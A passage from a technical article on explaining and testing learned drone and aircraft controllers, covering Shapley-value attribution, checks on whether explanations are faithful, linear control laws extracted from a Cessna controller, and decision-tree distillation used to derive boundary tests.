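| 20° to the right | Pillar | −16°/s |

If the goal's direction changes first, it adds 10, and the pillar then changes the command from 10 to −16, a contribution of −26. If the pillar comes first, it contributes −20, and the goal then adds 4. Each input's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, so the goal's is 7 and the pillar's is −23. They sum to −16, the full difference between the actual and reference commands.

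For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i. Here f(S) is the command when only the inputs in S have their actual values, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) lists four conditions that only Shapley values satisfy. For example, the contributions must add up to the total change, and an input that never changes the command must receive zero.

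These conditions do not determine the reference. For the same policy and command, if the reference goal were already 20 degrees to the right, the pillar's contribution would be −26 and the goal's would be zero.

There is also more than one way to fill in a missing input. Beechey and colleagues describe a car that passes two road signs, one pointing right with a distance of 10 miles and one pointing left with a distance of 2 miles. If the car follows only the arrows and the calculation fills in missing inputs from situations the car encounters, the arrow and the distance receive equal credit, because either one identifies the sign. If the calculation instead fills in each input independently, the distance correctly receives no credit, but the calculation includes signs that do not exist, such as one pointing right with a distance of 2 miles. The car's response to such a sign may be meaningless.

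### DeepSHAP and the reference input

An exact calculation needs the command for every combination of inputs, about a million for 20 inputs. He and colleagues used DeepSHAP, an approximation that needs only one backward pass through the network. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's value on the actual input with its value on the reference input. If a neuron's sum changes by Δx and its output by Δy, the simpler of DeepLIFT's two rules treats the neuron as a multiplication by Δy/Δx.

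He and colleagues use a small example to show why they did not simply use the gradient, the slope of the output at the actual input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

When x rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The function is flat beyond x = 1, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero and a gradient-based method would give x no credit. DeepLIFT instead compares the two end points. The inner sum, 1 − x, falls by 2 and the maximum falls by 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 and x receives the full credit of 1.

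The same rule can give a wrong answer when inputs push the output in opposite directions. For max(0, 2a − b), with a and b both rising from 0 to 1, the exact Shapley values are 1.5 for a and −0.5 for b, but the rule gives 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

The reference input was a takeoff in an empty scene, with the goal 70 metres straight ahead and all speeds at zero. For this input, the network commanded a forward speed of 3.71 metres per second, almost no climb and a right turn at 4.15 degrees per second. Every explanation divides up the difference between these commands and the ones the network gave in the situation being explained.

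### Heat maps and sentences for one flight

The last image-processing layer of the network produces several maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The network averages each map into a single number, called an image feature, and combines these features with the six state values. DeepSHAP calculates how much each feature contributed to a command. For each of the three commands, He and colleagues then add the maps together, weighted by these contributions, to produce a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most.

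A program also writes a short sentence. It describes a forward speed below the reference as "slow down" and one above it as "speed up", with similar phrases for climbing and turning. It then names the inputs that contributed most. The papers show the results for three moments in one simulated flight:

| Time step | Description | Main cause according to DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow down, keep altitude, turn right | Angle to the goal |
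| 53 | Slow down, climb, turn right | Image features |
| 89 | Slow down, climb, turn left | Image features |

The first explanation is partly convincing. The quadrotor needed to turn because it was not facing the goal, but at step 0 it had just taken off and presumably had little speed to lose. "Slow down" means only that the commanded speed was below 3.71 metres per second, which someone reading the explanation during a flight would not know.

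At step 53, the quadrotor was close to a stone, and it slowed down, climbed and turned right. He et al. attribute the slower speed to a feature that responded to both edges of the stone, the climb to one that responded to the stone and some ground, and the right turn to one that responded to the stone's right edge and the free space beside it. Yet they also read the heat map as showing that the network had detected the left edge. The quadrotor might have turned right to get away from the left edge or to reach the space beyond the right one, and the heat map doesn't show which explanation is correct.

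### Average contributions over 20 flights

He and colleagues also combined the contributions from 20 flights, or 2,858 time steps. Two image features contributed most to the forward speed, followed by the current speed. The angle to the goal contributed most to the turn rate, and larger angles generally contributed more. One would expect this from a policy that steers towards its goal.

The chart ranks the horizontal distance to the goal first for climb speed, which is odd because the vertical distance seems more relevant. An engineer could investigate by changing only the horizontal distance and checking whether the quadrotor starts to climb.

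Such averages are less useful for the clearance requirement because they count every step equally. If the quadrotor spends most of a flight in open space, the angle to the goal can rank first for steering even when the policy ignores that angle near obstacles. A tester would need a separate ranking for the steps within, say, 5 metres of a stone, and another for the flights that ended in a crash.

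### From simulation to a real tree

Before flying outdoors, He and colleagues retrained the network in a second simulator with trees as obstacles. They fixed the height at 5 metres, removed the climb command and limited the forward speed to 1 metre per second. The success rate in simulation was again about 75 per cent. The journal version instead reports about 95 per cent after retraining, and 46 successes in 50 evaluation flights.

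The real quadrotor had to fly around one large tree. The 2020 paper shows a successful flight, and the journal version reports four successes in five attempts. The commands oscillated as the quadrotor avoided the tree. In 2020, He and colleagues wrote that the commands had been smooth in simulation and attributed the oscillation to the difference between simulation and reality. The journal version reports that the commands also oscillated in simulation, but with much smaller swings.

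Ten seconds into one of the real flights, the network commanded a left turn of 23.3 degrees per second, mainly because of the image features, according to the explanation. A second later, it commanded a gentler left turn. At 12 seconds, the tree had left the camera's view and the network commanded a right turn, which the explanation attributed mainly to the angle to the goal. He and colleagues conclude that the limited field of view contributed to the oscillation, because a policy without memory turns back towards the goal as soon as the obstacle disappears from the image.

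This is the most useful explanation in either paper because it leads directly to a test. A tester could place a tree just outside the camera's view, between the quadrotor's heading and the goal, and check whether the quadrotor turns into it. However, an engineer could probably have reached the same conclusion by viewing the camera images alongside the commands.

Learned obstacle avoidance has become much better since the 2020 results. The policy in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) also uses depth images. It completed 20 real flights, totalling 589 metres, without a collision, including one through dense undergrowth at up to 3.8 metres per second, although it still oscillated in yaw at first. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a 1.2-megabyte network running entirely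 on the drone reached its goal in 14 of 17 flights across three indoor obstacle courses. The questions about explaining learned policies still apply to these newer systems.

### A turn with nothing to avoid

With no obstacle in view and the goal straight ahead, the network still turned right at 4.15 degrees per second. He et al. report this only as the starting point for their explanations, but an engineer could turn it into a test.

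The requirement might be that the commanded turn shall stay below 1 degree per second when the path is clear and the quadrotor faces the goal. The reference input is then a complete test input, and the network exceeds the limit by 3.15 degrees per second. Unlike some counterexamples from a verifier, this situation can easily occur in flight, because it is an ordinary takeoff. If the empty scene is symmetrical, the network also fails the mirror-image rule for metamorphic testing, and following that rule is safe here because there is nothing to hit.

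As with the glider, later commands may correct this one, so the tester should also fly the whole 70 metres across an empty field. If the turn command fell to zero only when the goal appeared 5 degrees to the left, the quadrotor would still reach the goal, but along a curve that strays a little over 2 metres from the direct line. Whether that deviation is acceptable depends on the mission.

The explanations cannot reveal this fault, because DeepSHAP divides among the inputs only the difference between the controller's command and the reference command. The unwanted turn is already in the reference command, so DeepSHAP does not attribute it to any input. The engineer learns more about this fault from the reference command than from the explanation.

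### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what influenced the policy. The 2020 paper reports that some of its explanations "don't make sense", and both versions describe feature attribution as "pretty shallow". An explanation that makes no sense might be faithful and reveal a fault in the policy, or it might be wrong, and the engineer has to know which before changing anything.

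Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already shown how to check explanations based on heat maps, using agents that play Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and researchers had suggested that trained agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The heat map did highlight the tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel, so the tunnel alone could not explain it. They also found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 earlier papers, and only three of the claims had further experimental support. They recommend using heat maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game.

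The same method would work for the stone at step 53. If the free space beyond the right edge caused the turn, blocking that space with a second stone should weaken or reverse the turn. If the left edge caused it, moving only that edge should have more effect than blocking the space. Such changes are easy to make in a simulator, but neither version of the quadrotor paper reports any.

Later researchers developed more general checks. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five saliency-map methods on four games. One check scrambled the network's weights to see whether the heat map changed, since a map that stays the same doesn't depend on what the network learned and cannot explain its decisions. Another removed parts of the image to see whether the highlighted parts mattered to the network's decisions. *XRL-Bench*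 (2024) offers similar measurements in a common set of tools. It replaces important inputs with reference values, and also measures how much an explanation changes after a small change to the input. However, replacing inputs can produce images unlike any in training, so a large change in the command may be partly due to the unfamiliar image.

Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also applied SHAP values to a drone, but used them to detect attacks. They attacked a simulated drone's policy by making small changes to its depth images, which reduced the share of completed courses from 97 to 35 per cent. A second neural network monitored the SHAP values for signs of an attack and was correct 91 per cent of the time. That accuracy does not show that the SHAP values are faithful, because the detector only needs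 attacks to change them in a recognisable way.

Even a faithful explanation of a command may reveal little about whether a requirement is met. At the first junction in Beechey and colleagues' example, the arrow makes the car turn right, but a left turn would reach the destination by an equally long route. The arrow therefore explains the turn but does not affect the length of the journey. Similarly, an explanation of why a quadrotor passed a pillar on the right does not show whether it kept 1 metre away.

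### Helping people predict failures

He et al. intended their heat maps and sentences partly for people without technical training, but report no study with such users. Research on other systems gives mixed results. Much of it concerns counterfactual explanations, which show how a different situation or action would have changed the result. For a quadrotor, such an explanation might be "if the pillar had been 1 metre further left, the quadrotor would have flown straight on".

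In *RACCER* (2023), people who had seen counterfactual explanations correctly predicted an agent's next action 76 per cent of the time. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) found that counterfactuals helped people understand agents' strategies but not choose the right agent for a task. It also cites a study in which showing people heat maps with the important moments helped no more than showing the moments alone. This result is discouraging for the quadrotor's heat maps, which are more like the ones in that study than like counterfactuals.

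Predicting an ordinary action is also easier than predicting a failure. *ACTER* (2024) came closer to studying failure prediction by showing people crashes on a simulated motorway with counterfactual explanations. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. Engineers who know reinforcement learning might do better, but the study did not include them.

A similar study for drones would be fairly simple. One group would watch videos of a policy's flights, and another would watch the same videos with explanatory heat maps and sentences. Both groups would then predict which new obstacle arrangements would bring the quadrotor within 1 metre of an obstacle, and researchers would check the predictions in simulation. If the second group did no better, the explanations would have little value for choosing tests.

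Testers can also measure importance without needing a person to interpret it. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) ranks situations by how much the policy's decision matters in them, rather than ranking the inputs behind a decision. In one example, a simulated drone must reach a goal without hitting buildings, in a model with about 25,500 states and random wind. Testing the highest-ranked situations first reduced the number of samples needed to verify the policy.

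## Explaining learned attitude and descent controllers

An attitude controller is easier to explain than a policy that steers by depth images because it has only a few inputs, each a physical quantity with a known effect on the aircraft. Engineers can therefore compare an explanation with the predictions of flight mechanics, and sometimes they can write the explanation as a formula and use it to control the aircraft. Three groups have applied Shapley values to learned controllers of this kind, all in simulation and with the controller as the only learned part of the system.

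| Aircraft | What the policy commands | Learning method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna Citation business jet | Elevator, ailerons and rudder | Keeps learning during flight | Nearly linear control laws that change over time |
| Flying wing without a tail | Attitude on three axes | Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | Some inputs compensate for coupling and delay |
| Unpowered high-speed passenger vehicle | Angle of attack | PPO | Altitude influences the commands most |

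None of these aircraft is a drone, but the method also works on drones. *Evaluating reinforcement learning-based neural controllers for quadcopter navigation in windy conditions* (Andres, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) applied Shapley values to quadcopter controllers trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

### A controller that keeps learning in flight

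In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, Van Zijl (2022) explained a controller for the Cessna at Delft University of Technology. One small network moves the elevator, the part of the tail that pitches the nose up or down. Another moves the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and the rudder, which swings the nose left or right. Conventional controllers set the pitch and roll rates that the networks must follow. The elevator network has ten hidden neurons and four inputs: the pitch rate q, the angle of attack α (the angle at which the wing meets the air), the pitch angle θ, and the error q − q_target.

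The learning method, incremental dual heuristic programming, does not need a model of the aircraft in advance. It estimates from recent measurements how small control movements affect the motion:

Δx(t+1) ≈ F · Δx(t) + G · Δu(t)

Here Δx is the change in the aircraft's state over one time step, Δu is the change in the control surfaces, and F and G are matrices that the method updates during flight. Another network estimates how a change in state would affect future rewards, which are higher when the tracking error is smaller. The method uses these estimates to adjust the controller's weights 50 times a second.

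This continual learning is a problem for Shapley values, which describe a fixed network. Van Zijl therefore developed constant-weight segment detection, which searches a recorded flight for periods in which the weights barely change:

1. Mark the start of the flight as a border.
2. Move forward in time, comparing every weight with its value at the last border. When any weight has changed by more than 5 per cent of the weights' full range, mark a new border.
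3. Discard any segment shorter than 200 time steps, or 4 seconds.
4. For each remaining segment, copy the weights from its midpoint into a frozen network and calculate the Shapley values of that network.

For example, if the weights range from −0.5 to 1.1 over the flight, a change of 0.08 in a single weight starts a new segment.

In a simulated flight of 270 seconds with climbs, descents and turns, the algorithm found eight segments for the elevator network, covering 77 per cent of the flight, and 16 for the other network, covering 68 per cent. The gaps include the periods when the controller was changing fastest, which a tester would particularly want to understand. Cutting the flight into segments of 0.4 seconds raised the elevator coverage to 99.6 per cent but produced 640 segments, too many to compare by eye. The frozen networks still differed from the real controller within some of these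 segments.

### Nearly linear control laws

Van Zijl plotted each input's Shapley value against the input itself. Within every segment, the points lay on a straight line. The networks have no constant terms, so the lines combine into a simple formula. With the slopes averaged over all segments, the elevator's movement away from its resting position is

elevator = −0.41 q − 0.14 α + 0.05 θ + 0.75 (q − q_target)

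with angles in degrees and rates in degrees per second. Positive values push the nose down.

Neural networks can represent far more complicated functions, and Van Zijl attributes the simplicity of this one to the small network and the simple task. The small commands probably contribute too, because the output neuron applies a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that is almost straight near zero. During this flight the elevator moved only about 1 degree from its resting position, although it can move 15 degrees in one direction and 20 in the other. For movements that small, the function differs from a straight line by less than 0.2 per cent.

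The term −0.41 q looks alarming on its own, because it raises the nose further when the nose is already rising. Van Zijl suggests that the network learned this to counteract the aircraft's natural resistance to pitching, and points out that the larger error term keeps the overall response stabilising. Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see:

elevator = 0.34 q − 0.75 q_target − 0.14 α + 0.05 θ

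If the nose rises faster than intended, the elevator pushes it down. The first version is misleading because the pitch rate appears in two of the four inputs, and the Shapley calculation treats those two inputs as separate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a causal variant of SHAP that accounts for such dependence between inputs.

Van Zijl then replaced the learning controller with fixed linear formulas and repeated the flight. The aircraft remained stable and followed the planned profile. The ailerons moved almost exactly as before, and the sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side, stayed within 0.2 degrees. The pitch rate, however, was consistently off target, so the elevator network's continued learning had been helping to correct it. This flight test is much better evidence for an explanation than a plausible heat map, because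 a wrong formula could have sent the aircraft out of control.

Tracking error alone would not have shown that such a simple law was enough. Shapley values were not strictly necessary, though, because once the weights are frozen, an engineer can change one input at a time and measure the slope directly.

The explanation was most useful in a test with a fault. After 67 seconds, van Zijl reduced the ailerons' effect to a quarter of normal. The controller took about 50 seconds to follow the target roll rate closely again, and its aileron slopes became steeper, as expected. But the rudder slopes also became steeper, although the rudder had no fault, and peaks in sideslip grew from about 0.1 to 0.5 degrees. Van Zijl thinks this probably happened because the ailerons and rudder share hidden neurons, so relearning one disturbs the other. Testing alone would have shown the larger sideslip, but the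 slopes also suggested its cause and a possible remedy. The remedy, which van Zijl did not try, is to give the rudder its own network.

Van Zijl acknowledges that the slopes describe what the controller does but not why it learned to do it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* (Lemos, 2022) addresses why for pitch control of the same type of aircraft. Its method splits the reward into parts and predicts each part separately. An engineer could then see, for instance, whether the controller selected a command because the predicted tracking was more accurate or because the predicted elevator movement was smaller.

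### Near the stall and in a sideslip

Van Zijl's flight involved only gentle manoeuvres, for which conventional linear controllers also work well. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023) repeated the analysis with the same type of controller and aircraft, but in conditions where the aircraft's response is not linear. In two manoeuvres the aircraft pitched up and down at 56 to 58 metres per second, just above its stall speed of about 55, where the wings lose much of their lift. In the third it rolled from side to side while flying with 13 degrees of sideslip.

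Training was much harder, taking 500 to 1,000 simulated seconds instead of about 60, and roughly half the attempts failed on the slower of the two pitching manoeuvres. In the faster one, the aircraft repeatedly stalled and recovered. The learned controller may have contributed little to these recoveries, since a simple conventional controller recovered in much the same way. The learned controller became unstable later in that run, but the researchers left this part out of their analysis, so their explanation can't show why it stopped working.

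Another test used 14 degrees of sideslip. Holding this angle takes 21.89 degrees of rudder, but the rudder can deflect only 21.77 degrees. The controller commanded more and more rudder and never settled. No controller could have passed this test, so the failure is not evidence of a flaw in this one.

For the three manoeuvres that worked, the researchers chose a period in which no weight varied by more than 10 per cent of the largest weight, and again found straight lines. The resulting formulas closely matched the recorded commands for the ailerons and rudder but were wrong for the elevator. In the slower pitching manoeuvre, the real elevator moved at two frequencies at once, and the formula reproduced only one.

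The Shapley values described the frozen network correctly, but the real controller kept changing. The researchers divided the period studied in one manoeuvre into 10 shorter segments, and a single elevator cycle of the other into 6. The slopes of the lines varied between segments, and the combined formulas followed the elevator much better. They compare this to gain scheduling, in which a conventional autopilot switches between linear controllers as conditions change. The lines curved slightly only during stall recovery, probably because conditions changed too quickly for the controller to adjust its slopes.

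The controller was linear almost everywhere, but no single linear law held throughout. Simulated flights had already exposed the training failures, the instability and the rudder limit, but the explanation showed that small changes in weights can noticeably alter the control law, so a test of this controller is valid only for the weights it had when tested. The researchers found this only because they compared the formula with the recorded commands, and they would have reported a law that the elevator did not follow if they had relied on the straight lines alone.

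Learned flight controllers are not always linear either. The thesis version of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* also examines a controller that learned non-linear control laws. It was trained with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that finishes learning before the flight.

### Shapley values over time on a flying wing

A flying wing has no tail to steady it. To turn its nose, it increases the drag on one wing, and a movement about one axis easily disturbs the others. In *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for three-axis robust attitude control*, Yue, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks for pitch, roll and yaw, one after another. Each network receives measurements that describe the coupling between axes, and earlier measurements that help it allow for the delay before the control surfaces respond. The reward has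 separate goals for accuracy, stability and the speed of control movements. According to Yue and colleagues, this leads the networks to control the aircraft piecewise, behaving differently in different situations. A single straight line for each input would therefore describe the networks' behaviour poorly.

Yue and colleagues plotted how each input's Shapley value changed during a flight and interpreted the curves using flight dynamics. For example, a roll tends to disturb the aircraft's pitch. If the roll rate's contribution to the pitch command rises during the roll and then fades, the pitch network is probably compensating for the disturbance. Averages over whole flights, like those for He and colleagues' quadrotor, would hide such a brief effect. Yue and colleagues used the curves to explain how the networks control the aircraft and compensate for coupling and delay, and what makes them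 robust.

In simulation, the networks followed commands quickly and very precisely, and remained stable in severe turbulence and with large errors in the aircraft model. These results are good evidence that the controller works, but not that the explanation is correct, because a controller can withstand turbulence for reasons other than those its Shapley values suggest. A tester could check the explanation by fixing the roll-rate input of the pitch network at zero and repeating the roll. If the network uses this input to compensate, the pitch error should grow. Because some inputs allow for delay, a tester could also make the control surfaces respond more slowly than they did in training.

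### Testing and explaining an emergency descent

In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, Raz, Nolan and colleagues (2022) evaluated a policy by varying the flight conditions, calculating Shapley values and comparing the policy with an accepted solution. The unpowered vehicle starts at an altitude of 30 kilometres and a speed of 3 kilometres per second. In an emergency it must descend to 3 kilometres as quickly as possible and finish in nearly level flight. Once a second, the policy receives the time, altitude, speed and flight-path angle (how steeply the vehicle is climbing or descending) and chooses one of 11 angles of attack between −20 and 20 degrees. It is a guidance policy, because a separate flight control system would have to produce the chosen angle.

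Raz and colleagues varied the starting conditions to find where the policy works. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which for 50 flights divides the range of each quantity into 50 equally likely intervals and uses each interval once, so the samples don't cluster as random ones can. The table gives the largest variation at which all flights succeeded.

| Starting condition | Normal value | Largest variation | Resulting range |
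|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 30 km | 5% | 28.5 to 31.5 km |
| Speed | 3 km/s | 20% | 2.4 to 3.6 km/s |
| Flight-path angle | 0° | 10% | Probably −2° to 2° |

The last range is uncertain because 10 per cent of zero is zero. The spread of the samples suggests that the percentages refer to an angle of 20 degrees.

The altitude range is narrow compared with the range used in training. Starting altitudes in training had a standard deviation of 5 kilometres, so about three-quarters of the training flights began outside the range in which the policy proved reliable. Unfamiliar conditions alone therefore do not explain the failures. Even inside the range, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent.

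Raz and colleagues also disturbed the policy during the descent. Replacing its command with a fixed one for 5 seconds did no harm in the first 20 seconds but caused failures after 25 seconds, when the vehicle has to level out. Random errors of up to 2 degrees in the angle of attack were harmless, but with errors of up to 4 degrees the researchers found a failure after 1,000 runs. False altitude readings lasting 10 seconds had no noticeable effect early in the descent unless they were very large, but they caused a failure between 20 and 40 seconds.

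The explanation is based on about 39,000 data points from 1,000 descents. Altitude had the most influence on the policy's commands, followed by speed, while time and flight-path angle had little influence. The paper connects this result to its tests, in which the policy was also most sensitive to altitude.

An input's influence on a policy's actions does not determine how sensitive the policy's performance is to that input. If a policy ignored altitude completely, altitude would have a Shapley value of zero, but the policy could still fail if the vehicle started higher than usual.

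There is also a problem with the published Shapley values. Raz and colleagues list them for several moments in one descent, including two at which the command changes sharply:

| Data point | Angle of attack | Altitude | Speed | Time and flight-path angle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | −10° | 3.35 | 1.92 | 0.31 | 5.58 |
| 34 | 0° | 3.84 | 1.42 | 0.32 | 5.58 |
| 41 | 0° | 5.21 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 5.58 |
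| 42 | 20° | 5.37 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 5.58 |

The angle of attack rises by 30 degrees over these four points. The sum of the Shapley values represents the command's difference from the reference, so it should rise too, whatever the units, but it stays the same. These values therefore cannot explain the commands beside them, and the ranking of the inputs needs checking before anyone relies on it. Comparing the sums with the commands takes a minute with a calculator, and any tester who receives a set of Shapley values should do it first.

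The comparison with an accepted solution was more informative. Raz and colleagues used a conventional optimisation method to calculate the fastest possible descent, which took 27.1 seconds. The policy was supposed to minimise descent time but took 35.5 seconds, or 31 per cent longer. The fastest descent holds the angle of attack at −20 degrees for more than half the flight and then pulls up, whereas the policy dives less steeply at first. Some difference was inevitable, because the optimiser could change the angle continuously and the policy only once a second. The robustness tests could not have detected the extra 8 seconds, because they counted any safe arrival as a success. The Shapley values could not have revealed the delay either, and in this case the explanation added little to the testing.

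### From an explanation to a requirement

A formula like the one for the Citation's elevator can become a test if an engineer adds limits and conditions. Suppose an explanation of a quadrotor's attitude controller finds that the commanded pitch rate is almost linear in the pitch error, at 4 degrees per second for each degree of error. The requirement might be:

While the pitch error is at most 10 degrees and the quadrotor is otherwise steady, the commanded pitch rate shall be within 10 per cent of 4 times the error.

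Suppose also that the controller really computes 100 · tanh(error / 25), where tanh is the S-shaped function from the Citation's networks. A tester would then see these results:

| Pitch error | Linear prediction | Actual command | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 20°/s | 19.7°/s | 1% |
| 10° | 40°/s | 38.0°/s | 5% |
| 40° | 160°/s | 92.2°/s | 42% |

The first two tests pass. The requirement does not cover the third, and should not, because the controller may recover well from a tilt of 40 degrees without following the line. For large errors, the earlier requirement to settle within 2 degrees in half a second is a better test. If the engineer had explained only flights with errors below 10 degrees, the explanation would not have shown where the line starts to bend.

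The explanation can suggest which relationship to test, but it should not be the only source for the slope of 4 and the 10 per cent margin, just as the delivery drone's wind limit should not have come from its own results. The acceptable slopes have to come from the vehicle's dynamics and its mission, because a slope that is too low corrects errors too slowly and one that is too high can make the quadrotor oscillate. A requirement taken directly from the explanation can still be used to detect unintended changes after retraining.

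The test must also change physically linked inputs together. For the Citation, an engineer might require the elevator to push the nose down when the pitch rate rises and its target stays the same. To test this with a rise of 1 degree per second, the tester has to raise both the pitch rate and the error by 1. Van Zijl's formula then gives 0.34 degrees nose-down, which passes. If the tester raises only the pitch rate, the unchanged error means that the target has risen too. The formula then gives 0.41 degrees nose-up, which is the right response but looks like a failure.

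Requirements about slopes may not carry over to other flight conditions. In van Zijl's gentle flight, a higher angle of attack moved the elevator slightly nose-up on average. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen found the opposite near the stall, which is sensible because lowering the nose helps to prevent a stall. A requirement based on van Zijl's result would wrongly fail a controller for this response. The requirement therefore needs to state the range of airspeeds and angles of attack where it applies. If the controller keeps learning, the tester also has to repeat the test with weights from many moments of the flight.

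Within those limits, a falsification search can look for the inputs where the command differs most from the linear prediction. Shapley values calculated from recorded flights cover only the states the aircraft visited, while the search can also try possible combinations that did not occur in those flights.

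## Replacing a neural policy with a decision tree

Van Zijl took linear formulas from an explanation of the Citation's controller and used them to fly the simulated aircraft. Engineers can do something similar with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about the inputs in which each sequence of answers leads to a leaf containing a command. Training a simpler model to imitate a more complex one is called distillation. Unlike Shapley values, which only describe a trained network, distillation produces a second controller that could fly the vehicle in its place.

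### Learning from a teacher network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm for turning a neural policy into a tree that engineers can verify. It works as follows:

1. Fly the neural policy, called the teacher, and record each state with the teacher's command.
2. Fit a tree to the records. The fitting program tries many thresholds for each input, keeps the one that best separates different commands, and repeats this within each part.
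3. Fly the tree.
4. Run the teacher on every state the tree reached and add its commands to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records and return to step 3. After the last round, keep the tree that performed best.

Without steps 3 and 4, the tree would learn only from the teacher's own flights. If the teacher always passes pillars at 2 metres, its flights contain no example of what to do at 1.2 metres, where a small error by the tree might take the quadrotor.

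VIPER also samples states more often when a wrong command could lose more reward. It weights each state by the difference in expected future reward between the best and worst commands. If these rewards are 40 and 38 in open space but 35 and 5 beside a pillar, the differences are 2 and 30, so VIPER samples the state beside the pillar 15 times as often. In the video game Pong, this weighting reduced the tree needed for a perfect score from 7,967 nodes (questions and leaves together) to 769.

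### A pole on a cart

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) distilled a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. The system is a simulated toy problem, not a drone, and only its controller was learned. The policy takes in the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation rate, and outputs a force between −3 and 3. It earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays within 0.2095 radians (12 degrees) of upright, and a run succeeds after 1,000 steps.

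The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, about 67,000 weights and biases in total. It was trained with TD3, the algorithm He and colleagues used for their quadrotor. The tree's depth was capped at seven, so it could have at most 128 leaves. Al-Tamari and Kadour replaced VIPER's loop with random noise, which they added to the teacher's commands while recording so that the data included recoveries from near-falls.

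They also gave the tree an extra input, which they call pole urgency:

urgency = θ + K · ω

Here θ is the pole's angle, ω its rotation rate and K a constant. A pole that leans right but is already swinging back needs less force than one that is still falling. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, so it would need many comparisons to approximate this relationship in steps, but only one if urgency is an input.

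The tree balanced the pole in all 50 test runs, so it lost no reward compared with the teacher. However, the reward is the same whether the pole is steady or shaking. Al-Tamari and Kadour describe the agreement between the two controllers' commands as strong, but they don't give a figure for it or say how many leaves the tree has.

The paper's stability analysis is weaker. It states that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, but also that the pole stays within the 0.209-radian limit, which it presents as proof of stability. These can't both be true, because a swing of 0.5 radians would have ended the run.

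Other research on the same kind of task shows that 50 successful runs prove little. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) could not verify that any of six tree policies with near-perfect scores was safe for 200 steps. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so 50 runs would almost certainly miss the failure. Bastani and colleagues found that neither their network nor the tree distilled from it was stable in the strict sense of settling at the balance point, although both had perfect scores. They obtained a provably stable tree only by using a conventional controller as the teacher, and the proof relied on an approximation of the physics.

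### Test inputs from the paths of a tree

A decision tree substitutes for the transitions that a neural policy lacks, because each path from the root to a leaf is a readable condition that leads to a known command.

Suppose a quadrotor 0.4 metres wide flies forward at 2 metres per second and chooses its sideways speed ten times a second. A pillar of radius 0.3 metres stands x metres ahead and y metres to the right, measured between centres. The quadrotor's tree has three leaves:

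| Path | Command |
|---|---|
| x > 3.4 | Fly straight on |
| x ≤ 3.4 and y ≥ 0 | Move left at 1 m/s |
| x ≤ 3.4 and y < 0 | Move right at 1 m/s |

The thresholds are 3.4 for x and 0 for y. Boundary value analysis places tests on each threshold and 1 centimetre to either side. If the quadrotor changes direction instantly, the results are:

| x | y | First command | Closest approach | Clearance requirement |
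|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.41 m | 0 | Straight on | 0.94 m | Fail |
| 3.40 m | 0 | Left | 1.02 m | Pass |
| 3.39 m | 0 | Left | 1.02 m | Pass |
| 3.40 m | 0.01 m | Left | 1.03 m | Pass |
| 3.40 m | −0.01 m | Right | 1.03 m | Pass |

In the first test, the quadrotor keeps flying straight for another tenth of a second and starts to move sideways only 3.21 metres from the pillar. It needs at least 3.36 metres, so raising the threshold to 3.6 metres would fix the fault. A real quadrotor would need an even higher threshold, because it takes time to change direction.

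The verdicts come from the 1-metre limit, because an oracle based on the tree's own commands would pass the first test.

Saha, Aggarwal and Hans automated a similar approach in *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021). Their tool fits a tree to a model, spreads test inputs evenly over the tree's paths and runs them on the original model. They tested classifiers for tabular data, such as credit records, so each test was a single row. For a flight controller, the tester also has to check that the vehicle can reach the chosen state. A small tree needs a manageable number of tests. One with 128 leaves has 127 threshold questions, so three tests for each make 381.

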